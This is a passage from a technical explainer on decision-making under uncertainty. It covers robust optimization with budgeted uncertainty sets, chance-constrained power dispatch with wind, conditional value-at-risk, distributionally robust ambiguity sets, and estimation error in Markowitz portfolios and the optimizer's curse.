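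A robust constraint stands for infinitely many ordinary ones, one for each possible set of coefficients, so a solver can't check them one by one. For the interval and ellipsoidal sets, the margin formulas replace them all with a single constraint. The interval version remains a linear program if each |xj| is replaced by a new variable yj with −yj ≤ xj ≤ yj. The ellipsoidal margin contains a square root, so the problem is no longer a linear program, but it is still convex and good algorithms exist for it.

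The budgeted set is harder because which t's are largest depends on the plan. The modeler could write one constraint for every choice of Γ coefficients, but choosing 10 out of 29 gives about 20 million constraints. Bertsimas and Sim avoid this by using the dual linear program.

For a fixed plan, the t's are fixed numbers, and finding the worst case is itself a linear program:

```
maximize     t1·z1 + ... + tn·zn
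subject to   z1 + ... + zn ≤ Γ
             0 ≤ zj ≤ 1            for each j
```

Its dual has a variable q for the budget and a variable pj for each limit zj ≤ 1:

```
minimize     Γ·q + p1 + ... + pn
subject to   q + pj ≥ tj           for each j
             q ≥ 0,  pj ≥ 0        for each j
```

Any feasible q and p give an upper limit on the worst case. Since tj ≤ q + pj, the sum of the tj·zj is at most q·(z1 + ... + zn) + p1·z1 + ... + pn·zn. The z's add up to at most Γ and none of them exceeds 1, so this is at most Γ·q + p1 + ... + pn. The duality theorem of linear programming adds that the smallest of these upper limits equals the worst case exactly. The robust constraint can therefore take this form:

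```
a1·x1 + ... + an·xn + Γ·q + p1 + ... + pn ≤ b
q + pj ≥ dj·yj                     for each j
-yj ≤ xj ≤ yj                      for each j
q ≥ 0,  pj ≥ 0                     for each j
```

The solver now chooses q and p along with the plan, without a separate minimization. If any q and p satisfy these constraints, the worst case is at most Γ·q + p1 + ... + pn, so the plan is safe. Conversely, if a plan is safe, the optimal q and p of the dual satisfy the constraints. The constraints therefore allow exactly the robust plans. In the Wyndor plan with Γ = 1, the t's are 0.48 for doors and 1.2 for windows. Setting q to 1.2 and both p's to zero gives 4.8 + 12 + 1.2 = 18.

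For a constraint with 29 uncertain coefficients, this takes 30 new variables and 29 new constraints, plus the y's. The problem remains a linear program. If some decisions must be whole numbers, the robust version is still the same kind of problem as the original, and this is Bertsimas and Sim's main practical argument for using budgets instead of ellipsoids.

Ben-Tal and colleagues use the same step to prove more generally that solvers can efficiently handle the robust counterpart of a linear program whenever the uncertainty set is convex and has an explicit, manageable description. For nonlinear constraints, even finding the exact worst case can be too hard.

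Ben-Tal and colleagues also advise keeping uncertain constraints as inequalities. Textbooks often turn an inequality into an equation by adding a variable for the unused amount, so that the Plant 3 constraint becomes 3D + 2W + s = 18, where s is the number of idle hours. This is harmless in ordinary linear programming, but when the hours per door and window are uncertain, a robust plan would have to fix s in advance and still satisfy the equation for every possible value of those hours. The only such plan makes nothing and leaves the plant idle for 18 hours.

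### The price of robustness

Bertsimas and Sim call the loss in the objective from protecting against data errors the price of robustness. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that protecting against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in each of the NETLIB problems. Each model therefore had a solution that could tolerate the errors and was almost as good as the nominal one.

Protecting against larger errors worsens the objective more. Bertsimas and Sim allowed errors of 2% in PILOT4, twenty times as large, and full protection then worsened the objective by 7.1%. They also solved a problem of choosing among 200 items to maximize the value of a cargo without exceeding a weight limit, when each item's weight may be wrong by 10%. The table shows how much different budgets worsen the objective in the two problems.

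| Problem | Upper limit on the chance of a violation | Loss in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 45% | 0.13% |
| Cargo | 4.2% | 1.09% |
| Cargo | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| Cargo | None possible | 5.5% |
| PILOT4 | 50% | 3.68% |
| PILOT4 | 15.9% | 6.51% |
| PILOT4 | 2.3% | 6.90% |
| PILOT4 | None possible | 7.11% |

Accepting a 0.57% chance of exceeding the weight limit in the cargo problem avoids nearly three quarters of the loss in objective value from full protection, but accepting a similar risk in PILOT4 avoids almost none of the loss. Bertsimas and Sim attribute this to PILOT4's small number of uncertain coefficients, at most 29 in any constraint, which makes errors less likely to cancel out. To keep the chance of a violation below 1%, Γ has to be 5 in a constraint with 5 uncertain coefficients, which is full protection, but only about 24 in a constraint with 100 and 105 in one with 2,000.

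The table for constraint 372 shows a related difficulty. With errors of 0.1%, the largest error accounts for 53.7 of the possible 104.9, and the two largest together account for 78.1. A budget of two errors therefore covers about three quarters of the worst case for that plan.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

Critics usually object that robust optimization gives up profit to guard against combinations of errors that will almost never happen. Bertsimas and Sim make this objection to Soyster's model, and they designed their budget to address it, as the ellipsoid was designed to do earlier.

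Ben-Tal and Nemirovski reply that some constraints allow no exceptions. A chemical plant can't mix more of a component than its previous stage produced. A structure that bends severely under an unexpected force is useless, however well it carries the expected one. In their 2002 survey, they design a frame of thin bars to be as rigid as possible under a given load. A different load with only 1% of the force bends this design 17 times as much as the full intended load does. Their robust design withstands such loads and is only 0.24% less rigid under the intended one.

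Engineers commonly take similar precautions. Ben-Tal and colleagues note that bridge designers routinely make parts 30% to 50% thicker than their calculations require. An uncertainty set also adds a safety margin, but puts it where the plan is most sensitive to errors. The main alternative is a chance constraint, which has to hold only with a stated probability. Using one requires some knowledge of how likely each error is, and Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that nobody knows this for PILOT4's coefficients.

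Independence is also a strong assumption. If one badly calibrated instrument produced all seven coefficients in constraint 372, they could easily all be 0.1% too small in magnitude, and the "worst case" would occur. Bertsimas and Sim offer a version for this situation, in which the budget limits the number of underlying causes that go wrong rather than the number of coefficients.

The objection is more convincing when the planner could have waited. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* includes an example with these constraints, where a can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5:

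```
x1 + x2 = 1
a·x1 + x2 ≥ 1
x1 + (2 - a)·x2 ≥ 1
x1, x2 ≥ 0
```

The plan x1 = 1, x2 = 0 works if a is at least 1, and the plan x1 = 0, x2 = 1 works if a is at most 1, so someone who learns the value of a before deciding can always choose a feasible plan. But only the first plan works at a = 1.5 and only the second works at a = 0.5, so no plan is robust, and robust optimization in its basic form reports that the problem is infeasible.

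The two authors prove that this gap disappears if the errors in different constraints vary independently and the plans stay within fixed bounds. The robust optimum is then no worse than the optimum for the least favorable data. In the example, the errors are linked, since a higher coefficient in one constraint means a lower one in the other. Adjustable robust optimization, a later extension, lets some decisions depend on data that arrive after the first decisions, so it suits planning over time.

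### What the guarantee assumes

The basic method assumes that the planner fixes every decision before learning the true data, that no constraint violation is acceptable while the data are in the uncertainty set, and that the planner is not responsible for what happens when the data fall outside it. Nemirovski stresses that these assumptions cannot be taken for granted.

The limit on responsibility matters because the solver uses up whatever margin it has. The robust Wyndor plan for 10% intervals takes exactly 18 hours when doors and windows both need 10% more time than recorded. If they need 12% more, the plan takes 18.3 hours and fails. The choice of uncertainty set changes how much error the plan can tolerate, but the best plan still tends to leave no margin beyond that. The globalized robust counterpart, an extension that Ben-Tal and colleagues describe, also limits how quickly violations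 may grow as the data move outside the set.

A gross error can easily put the true value outside the range that a robust model allows for. Suppose again that someone types 0.3 instead of 3 for the hours a door needs in Plant 3, and that the modeler allows for 10% errors in every coefficient. The interval for doors is then 0.27 to 0.33, far from the true value of 3. The robust constraint is 0.33D + 2.2W ≤ 18, and the plan with four doors and six windows satisfies it with more than three hours to spare, although the plan actually needs 24 hours.

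Robust optimization also takes the structure of the model as given. Ben-Tal and colleagues define an uncertain problem as a collection of problems with the same variables and constraints, in which only the numbers differ. Any constraint the modeler forgot is therefore missing from every problem in the collection. If Dantzig had allowed for a 10% error in every figure in his food tables, his model would still have had no limit on salt.

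## Power grids with wind: limits that must hold with high probability

Chance constraints, which have to hold only with a stated probability, are older than robust optimization. They came from a problem at Standard Oil of New Jersey, which in the 1950s wanted a plan for making, storing and distributing heating oil when demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) published the method in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*.

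In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972), Charnes, Cooper and colleagues describe how they first modeled an oil company's planning as a game against nature, in which the weather is always the worst possible for the plan. They gave this up because "clairvoyant malevolence" didn't seem a good description of weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but no plan could always do so, because a cold enough winter would need more oil than the company could supply. This had already happened several times. They therefore wrote the policy as a rule that must hold almost all the time, and left the remaining cases to emergency measures.

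### Why the cheapest dispatch overloads lines

Grid operators solve a similar problem every fifteen minutes to an hour. They choose how much each controllable generator produces to meet forecast demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the limit of any generator or power line. These output levels are called the dispatch. Between runs, some generators automatically raise or lower their output to keep supply equal to demand. *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett, 2012) examines how this works when much of the power comes from wind.

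Suppose a city uses 200 megawatts (MW). A line that can carry up to 100 MW connects it to a wind farm and a gas plant. The wind farm is forecast to produce 40 MW, and the gas plant costs $20 per megawatt-hour. A second plant, inside the city, costs $50 per megawatt-hour. The cheapest dispatch fills the line by running the remote gas plant at 60 MW, and the city plant supplies the other 100 MW. This costs $6,200 an hour.

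Now suppose the two plants share the balancing equally. If the wind farm produces 10 MW more than forecast, each plant produces 5 MW less, and the line carries 105 MW. The plan leaves the line no slack, so it overloads whenever the wind exceeds the forecast, which is about half the time. Constraint 372 of PILOT4 failed in half of the random draws for the same reason.

An overloaded line heats up and sags, and if this goes on for long enough, it touches something or arcs and goes out of service. If several important lines go out, the failure can spread across the grid. Bienstock and colleagues note that dispatching for the forecast alone worked well while demand was the main uncertainty, because demand changes little in fifteen minutes, but wind can change a lot in that time.

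### From a probability to a safety margin

Take a constraint a1·x1 + ... + an·xn ≤ b whose coefficients are independent and normally distributed, with means m1, ..., mn and standard deviations s1, ..., sn. For a fixed plan, the left side (the load) is a weighted sum of independent normal quantities, so it is normal too, with

```
mean                  M = m1·x1 + ... + mn·xn
standard deviation    S = √(s1²·x1² + ... + sn²·xn²)
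```

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. The load stays within the limit with probability Φ((b − M)/S). If the allowed chance of a violation is ε, the constraint becomes:

```
Φ((b − M)/S)  ≥  1 − ε
(b − M)/S     ≥  Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)        because Φ is increasing
M + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)·S  ≤  b
```

The mean load plus a safety margin must not exceed the limit. The same steps work for a power line, because its flow in the model is a linear function of the wind errors. If the wind forecast in the example has a standard deviation of 12 MW, half of each error reaches the line, so S is 6 MW:

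| Allowed chance of overload | Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) | Average flow on the line | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 MW | $6,200 |
| 15.9% | 1 | 94 MW | $6,380 |
| 2.3% | 2 | 88 MW | $6,560 |
| 0.13% | 3 | 82 MW | $6,740 |

This is the margin of an ellipsoidal uncertainty set with radius Φ⁻¹(1 − ε). Because the distribution is known, a 1% chance of violation requires a radius of 2.33, compared with about 3 under the bound for errors known only to be independent and symmetric.

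S is the length of a vector, which is a convex function of the plan. When ε is at most one half, Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is zero or positive, so the left side is convex, and therefore so is the set of feasible plans. When ε is above one half, Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is negative, and more variation makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose two activities give independent loads, each with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and the limit is 9.5. Either activity alone stays within the limit 31% of the time. An even mixture of the two has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.71, and stays within the limit 24% of the time. If the constraint requires staying within the limit at least 30% of the time, both original plans are feasible but the even mixture is not, so the feasible set is not convex.

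Bienstock and colleagues also let the solver choose how the generators share the balancing. In the example, it is best for the remote plant to do all of it. When the wind farm produces 10 MW more, the remote plant produces 10 MW less, so the line stays at 100 MW. The cost returns to $6,200. Changes in output rarely cancel this completely in real grids, but the example shows how a dispatch can become much safer at little extra cost.

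### Overloads on the test grids

Bienstock and colleagues tested the standard dispatch on several grids, typically with a standard deviation of 30% of the forecast at each wind farm. (A bus is a node of the network.)

| Grid | Share of wind | Overloads under the standard dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| 118-bus test system | 5% | Five lines, each at least 8% of the time |
| Poland, 2,746 buses, demand raised by 10% | 2% | Six lines over 45% of the time, one over 10% |
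| Poland, 2,746 buses, 18 wind farms | 20% | Two lines half the time, one a third of the time |
| US Pacific Northwest, 2,209 buses | 9% | Eight lines, two of them about half the time |

On the Polish grid with 20% wind, the chance-constrained dispatch cut the largest overload probability by a factor of 200 and raised the cost by less than 1%. In the Pacific Northwest, it kept every line's chance of overload within the allowed 1%. Part of the improvement comes from the choice of balancing shares. The standard dispatch had to use equal shares, and Bienstock and colleagues acknowledge that other fixed shares would probably give different numbers.

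An operator could also protect the lines by using less wind. On a 39-bus system with 30% wind, five lines were overloaded more than 5% of the time even with a 10% buffer on the line limits. Cutting wind to 5% solved the problem, but the dispatch cost 1,275,020, compared with 264,000 for the chance-constrained dispatch with 30% wind. Bienstock and colleagues call this comparison crude, and it treats wind power as free. They also found that the generators whose output changed most were not obviously the ones near the overloaded lines, so adjusting the nearest plants by hand would not have been a good substitute for the chance-constrained dispatch.

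### When the wind distribution is wrong

The margin depends on the assumed distribution. To see how much, Bienstock and colleagues computed a dispatch for the Pacific Northwest that would limit overloads to 2.27% if wind errors were normal, and then drew 10,000 samples from other distributions:

| Actual distribution of wind errors | Highest overload probability of any line |
|---|---|
| Normal | 2.27% |
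| Laplace | 2.97% |
| Cauchy | 2.76% |
| Weibull, strongly skewed | 4.57% |
| Student's t, 2.5 degrees of freedom | 1.65% |

Errors in the forecast raised the overload probability more than errors in the shape of the distribution. When the actual average wind differed from the forecast by 25%, the highest overload probability reached 15%. With a 25% error in the standard deviation, it stayed under 6%. This matches the formula: if the actual standard deviation is 25% larger than assumed, a margin of two assumed standard deviations equals only 1.6 actual ones, which gives an overload probability of 5.5%.

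Recent work with heavier-tailed errors is less reassuring. Yi, Maldonado and Subramanyam (2025), in *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation*, aimed for a violation rate of at most 5% on the 118-bus system, with wind units replacing ten of its 19 generators. With normal errors they met the target. With Cauchy errors, the usual method, which fits one distribution to all the wind units together, led to a violation rate of about 20% in the worst constraint. Their own method reduced this to just under 10%. On 15 days of real European wind data, it again did better than the usual method, but its violation rate was higher than with Cauchy errors. That rate is a rough estimate because the held-out data covered only 288 quarter-hours.

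A Cauchy distribution has no finite standard deviation, so any estimate of it from data depends on a few extreme records. In one of Yi and colleagues' examples, a single normal distribution fitted to the total error of five wind units had a standard deviation of 92, although a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 described 91% of the data. Bienstock and colleagues had avoided this by scaling their Cauchy distribution to match the normal one at the 95th percentile, close to the point on which their limit depends.

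*Efficient Multi-Market Scheduling of Virtual Power Plants via Spectral Representation of Uncertainty* (2026) reports a much better result for groups of small power sources that operate as one plant. Of 161,613 constraints, only 31 exceeded the target violation rate of 5% in 10,000 random draws, and the highest rate was 5.17%, which is within sampling error of the target. But the draws came from the paper's own model of uncertainty, so the test supports the normal approximation inside that model, and real weather could differ from it.

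### Many limits at once

Bienstock and colleagues use single chance constraints, which limit the overload probability of each line separately. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that at least one line is overloaded, which is closer to what an operator cares about. If ten lines each have a 1% chance of overload, the chance of at least one overload is 9.6% when the overloads are independent and can reach 10% when they are not.

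The simplest way to enforce a joint limit is to divide it among the lines. This is safe, because the chance of at least one overload is never more than the sum of the separate chances, but it is often wasteful. Dividing 5% equally among the 2,866 lines of the Pacific Northwest grid leaves 0.0017% for each and raises the margin from 1.6 standard deviations to about 4.1, even though most lines are far below their limits.

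Another approach is to draw many wind scenarios and give each a yes-or-no variable that marks whether the plan may break the limits in that scenario. With 1,000 scenarios and a 5% limit, the plan may fail in up to 50. These variables make the problem slow to solve. *Explicit Ensemble Learning Surrogate for Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Javadi and Kargarian, 2025) instead trains classifiers on solved cases to separate safe dispatches from unsafe ones, and uses the classifiers as constraints. On the 118-bus system, its costs differed from the scenario method's by 0.03% on average. A close match in cost doesn't establish that the dispatches are equally safe, and a learned constraint can be wrong for cases unlike its training data.

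### The size of an overload

In the scenario version, the solver also chooses which 50 scenarios to leave unprotected. It saves the most money by choosing those that are most expensive to protect against, which tend to be the ones with the most extreme wind. A probability limit counts a 1 MW overload the same as a 100 MW one, so once a scenario is among the permitted failures, the model does not penalize a larger overload there.

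The t distribution in the wind tests shows how misleading this can be. It had the lowest overload probability in the table because a few enormous errors account for much of its standard deviation, which makes moderately large errors rarer. But a single error from this distribution is thousands of times as likely to exceed five standard deviations as a normally distributed one.

Conditional value-at-risk takes size into account. At level ε, it is the average of the worst ε share of outcomes. Let Y be the load minus the limit, so that a positive Y is a violation. Requiring the conditional value-at-risk of Y to be at most zero is equivalent to requiring, for some positive number t:

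```
average of max(0, Y + t)  ≤  ε·t
```

Whenever Y is positive, max(0, Y + t) is more than t. The average on the left is therefore at least t times the probability of a violation, so when t > 0 that probability can't exceed ε. When t = 0, the test requires Y never to be positive. Either way, any plan that passes the test satisfies the chance constraint. The test is convex whenever Y is convex in the plan, whatever the distribution, so modelers use it as an approximation when the chance constraint is intractable.

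Suppose that in 100 equally likely cases a line is overloaded in two, and in each of the next three worst cases it is 10 MW below its limit. This plan satisfies a 5% chance constraint whether the two overloads are 1 MW or 100 MW. The average load over the worst five cases is 5.6 MW below the limit with the small overloads and 34 MW above it with the large ones, so requiring this average to be at or below the limit rules out only the large overloads. This stricter requirement raises the cost even when errors are normally distributed. In the city example with ε at 2.3%, the margin rises from 2 standard deviations to 2.37, and the cost from $6,560 to $6,627.

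Bienstock and colleagues knew of this alternative but preferred a probability limit, because whether a line trips depends mainly on how long it stays overheated. That is reasonable, but they also say that a line heats faster when the overload is larger. A 2% probability is also only an indirect measure of how long an overload lasts. It could mean 18 seconds of overload in every quarter-hour, which a line may survive, or one entire quarter-hour in fifty, which may trip it.

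The 1981 article *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* made a broader criticism. It compared the method with recourse models, which include the corrective action after each outcome and its cost, and concluded that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". For heating oil, a recourse model would need a price for the emergency measures in a very cold winter. When nobody can put a price on a failure, it may be more honest to set a limit on its probability.

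### Guarding against a family of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization requires a chance constraint to hold for every distribution in a chosen family, called the ambiguity set. One such family contains all distributions with a given mean and standard deviation. No distribution has more than 1/(1 + k²) of its probability at or beyond k standard deviations above its mean, so a margin of √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations is always sufficient. For ε of 2.3%, the margin rises from 2 standard deviations to 6.55, and the cost in the city example rises to $7,380. The distribution that requires this margin is very different from that of wind, because it has only two possible values, one of them far above the mean.

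Bienstock and colleagues describe a narrower family, in which wind forecast errors are normally distributed but their means and variances can lie anywhere in an uncertainty set. Many recent papers instead build the family from past forecast errors. *Frequency Security-Aware Production Scheduling of Utility-Scale Off-Grid Renewable P2H Systems* (2026), on making hydrogen from wind and solar power, includes every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the distribution of those errors. This distance is the smallest average shift in the errors that turns one distribution into the other.

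With 100 records and a radius of 0.1 MW, for example, the records can move by 10 MW in total. If one record already causes an overload and the next three are 2, 3 and 5 MW short of causing one, moving those three uses up the 10 MW. The worst-case overload probability is then 4%, compared with 1% in the original records. A radius of zero would mean trusting the records completely.

The calculation needs the distance from each record to the nearest overload. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Certified Safety Radii in Forecast-Error Space*, point out that this distance is hard to find in a realistic grid, because the flow equations are nonlinear and the boundary of failure moves whenever the dispatch changes. The radius can shrink as records are added, but only slowly when many quantities are uncertain. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization*,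 show how to shrink it faster when those quantities vary independently.

### Objections from robust optimization

Ben-Tal and colleagues accept chance constraints for some applications, such as call centers, but think the conditions for using them are rarely met. One condition is that the distribution is known. Identifying a general distribution of many variables takes "an astronomical, completely unrealistic number of observations", so modelers resort to oversimplified guesses. Yi and colleagues partly address this by fitting a distribution to only two numbers for each line, the total wind error and the error weighted by its effect on that line. These suffice because the line's constraint depends on the wind errors only through those two sums. In all ten runs on the Polish grid with 50 wind units, fitting one distribution to all the units together led to a model with no feasible dispatch,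 while their method found a feasible dispatch each time. Their violation rates with heavy-tailed errors show that even a distribution of two numbers can be hard to fit.

Ben-Tal and colleagues also object that chance constraints are usually intractable. Checking a single plan can be difficult when ε is very small, and the feasible set is often not convex. Important exceptions include single constraints with normal errors and a class of joint constraints that the mathematician András Prékopa proved convex. Even convex problems can be hard to solve in practice. On the 2,746-bus Polish grid, a leading commercial solver ran for 3,392 seconds without finding a feasible dispatch.

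Bienstock and colleagues solved that grid in about 30 seconds by first leaving out the curved constraints. After each solution, they added a linear constraint tangent to the most violated curved one, and they repeated this 25 times. Because the curved constraints are convex, the added ones never exclude a feasible dispatch. However, the method relies on a linear approximation of power flow. *SOPF-Based Adaptive Droop Control for Hybrid AC--HVDC Grids Under Offshore Wind Uncertainty* (2026) uses the nonlinear equations, which are more realistic, but a local optimum is then no longer guaranteed to be global.

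The third objection is about decisions people make only once. A weekly lottery player can expect results to average out, but each person has only one pension, and Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that a 95% guarantee means much to a pensioner in the other 5%. Grid dispatch is more like the lottery, since an operator who dispatches every quarter-hour makes about 35,000 decisions a year. Brief overloads average out over that many intervals, but a cascading blackout does not. The case for limiting the size of overloads, or for a fully robust limit, is therefore strongest on the few lines whose loss could start a blackout.

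## Investment portfolios: choosing what is most overestimated

A grid operator learns within the hour how good a wind forecast was, but an investor may need decades to learn how good an estimate of a stock's average return was. The best-known method for choosing investments, which the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952, nevertheless treats such estimates as exact. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) describe it as still the workhorse of financial services.

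Markowitz's investor wants a high average return and a low variance, the square of the standard deviation. Let xi be the amount invested in asset i, mi its expected return above the risk-free interest rate, and Cij the covariance of assets i and j, which measures how strongly their returns move together. The problem is then:

```
maximize   m1·x1 + ... + mn·xn  −  (γ/2) · (sum of Cij·xi·xj over all i and j)
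```

The double sum is the variance of the whole portfolio, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. An amount can be negative, which means the investor borrows the asset, sells it, and has to buy it back later (a short sale). The problem is convex and easy to solve, but nobody knows the m's and C's, so investors usually plug in averages from past returns.

Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that this is why many professionals ignored the method. He wrote that its major problem is a tendency to maximize the effects of input errors, and that without constraints it can do worse than splitting the money equally. He still thought it used information more efficiently than many ad hoc techniques, provided that investors adjust the inputs and add sensible constraints.

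### Two assets that are almost the same

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an example with two assets. Both have a true mean return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. Suppose the investor instead estimates the first asset's mean return at 9%.

When two assets have equal standard deviations and correlation ρ, setting the derivatives of the objective to zero makes x1 proportional to m1 − ρ·m2 and x2 proportional to m2 − ρ·m1. In this example, those values are 9 − 7.92 = 1.08 and 8 − 8.91 = −0.91, which add up to 0.17. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 635% and −535%. For every $100 of savings, the investor sells $535 of the second asset short and buys $635 of the first.

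The model predicts a return of 14.4% for this portfolio. The real return is 8%, the same as for the equal split, but the standard deviation is 26% instead of 20%. The high correlation makes the position so extreme, because buying one asset and shorting the other looks like a profit with hardly any risk. At a correlation of 0.5, the same error would give weights of 59% and 41%.

An error of one percentage point is also ordinary. With ten years of data, each average return has a standard error of 6.3 points. Most of that error is common to both assets, but the estimated difference between them still has a standard error of 0.9 points.

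### The optimizer's curse

The same thing happens in any choice based on estimates. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and choosing the higher estimate then selects an overestimated option. The chosen option's estimate is therefore half a unit too high on average, although neither estimate is biased.

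Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. In their first example, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The gap grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly:

| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
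|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 3.24 |

The general proof takes a few lines. Let Vi be the estimate for option i and vi its true value. Call the option with the highest estimate w, for winner, and the one with the highest true value b, for best. Then:

```
Vw − vw  ≥  Vw − vb      because vb ≥ vw
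         ≥  Vb − vb      because Vw ≥ Vb
```

Option b is the same whatever the estimates are, and its estimate is unbiased, so Vb − vb averages zero. The average of Vw − vw therefore can't be negative. The proof doesn't need normal distributions or independent errors, but errors shared by all the options do reduce the gap. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) explains this with Smith and Winkler's two-option example, where the gap is zero if both estimates are always high or low together.

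Three equal options are the worst case, because even a perfect analysis couldn't separate them. Smith and Winkler also tried true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. The simulation behind those figures contained an error, which a consultant named Tim Nieman noticed, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, their article, replaced them:

| Δ, in standard deviations | Overestimate as first published | Corrected overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
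|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse is therefore a good deal more persistent than the original article suggested. At Δ = 1 the chooser usually picks the right option and still overestimates it by half a standard deviation. (Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, reproduce the old figures.)

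In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman, who published a similar analysis in 2007, stresses that the trouble is an overly optimistic estimate of what the choice is worth. The decision isn't necessarily bad, since with three identical options, no choice could have been better. The decision gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others, because the noisiest option has the best chance of looking outstanding.

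### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, called the prior, and an estimate V equals the true value v plus normal noise with standard deviation s. After seeing V, the logarithm of the probability density of v is, apart from a constant:

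```
−(v − m)²/(2τ²)  −  (V − v)²/(2s²)
```

This is a quadratic in v, so the updated distribution is also normal, and its mean is at the peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

```
(m − v)/τ² + (V − v)/s² = 0

v = m + k·(V − m),     where  k = τ²/(τ² + s²)
```

The analyst moves each estimate toward the prior mean, keeping a fraction k of the distance between them. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it is stronger when the noise is larger. It removes the curse because the shrunk value is the average true value among all cases that produce the same estimates. The choice depends only on the estimates, so it doesn't change that average.

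Shrinkage can also change which option ranks first. Suppose a typical fund returns 8%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between funds. Fund A has an estimated return of 12% with a standard error of 10 points, and Fund B has an estimated return of 10% with a standard error of 2 points. The shrunk estimates are 8.3% for A and 9.4% for B, so the investor should choose B.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the guarantee fails when the assumed prior differs from the true one. If three options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their estimates have noise of standard deviation 1, the option with the highest raw estimate has an average estimate of 1.20 and an average true value of 0.60.

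| Assumed prior | Fraction of the estimate kept | Shrunk estimate of the winner | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (correct) | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 90% | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 20% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 50% | 1.10 | 0.60 |

A prior that is too wide leaves most of the curse uncorrected, and one too narrow makes the analyst too pessimistic. The choice is the same in all four rows because the three options are equally noisy. In the two-fund example, a prior standard deviation of 30 points would rank A first again.

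Analysts with many options can use a hierarchical model to estimate the prior from the options themselves, but this helps only if the options are similar. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies such a model to experiments. Each effect has a normal prior whose variance combines a scale shared by all experiments with a factor specific to that experiment, so an unusual result can shrink less than the rest.

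Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities would come from, and considers a method that doesn't need a prior. The investor sets a minimum acceptable return and chooses the option whose estimate could be too high by the most standard errors before the return falls below that minimum. For a minimum of 7%, Fund A's estimate can be too high by 0.5 standard errors and Fund B's by 1.5, so this method also chooses B. If the minimum is above 9.5%, it chooses A.

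### Fourteen models against an equal split

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, used real returns to test how much these errors matter. Across seven monthly datasets, they compared 14 portfolio models with the rule of putting 1/N of the money in each of N assets. According to their 2006 draft, each model used the previous 120 months to choose a portfolio, held it for one month, and then moved the window forward by a month.

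Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. These are monthly figures from the draft:

| Assets | Markowitz, with hindsight | Markowitz, using only past data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US portfolios sorted by size and book value, with four factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

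Optimizing would have done far better than an equal split if the true average returns and covariances had been known, but with estimates it did worse on every dataset in the draft. For a set of industry portfolios, the optimized weights ranged from about −3.8 million percent to +970,000 percent.

None of the 14 models, most designed to cope with estimation error, consistently beat equal weighting. One of them shrank the estimated returns toward a common mean and did only slightly better than plain Markowitz. DeMiguel and colleagues explain that it still relied too much on the estimates, since it kept between about a third and two thirds of the differences between them. In the two-asset example, halving the difference between 9% and 8% still gives weights of 343% and −243%. The investor would have to remove more than 90% of the difference to avoid selling either asset short.

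The more successful models ignored expected returns and minimized variance while banning short sales. In the draft, this approach had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights on four of the six datasets reported, but the difference was statistically significant on only one.

DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data Markowitz's method needs. Suppose that only the expected returns are unknown, and the investor estimates them from M months of data. The errors act like random extra bets, which add variance but no average return. With N assets, the investor's average score falls from S²/(2γ) to (S² − N/M)/(2γ), where S is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the true optimum. If equal weighting has a Sharpe ratio of E, its best possible score is E²/(2γ). Optimizing is therefore better on average only when:

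```
M  >  N / (S² − E²)
```

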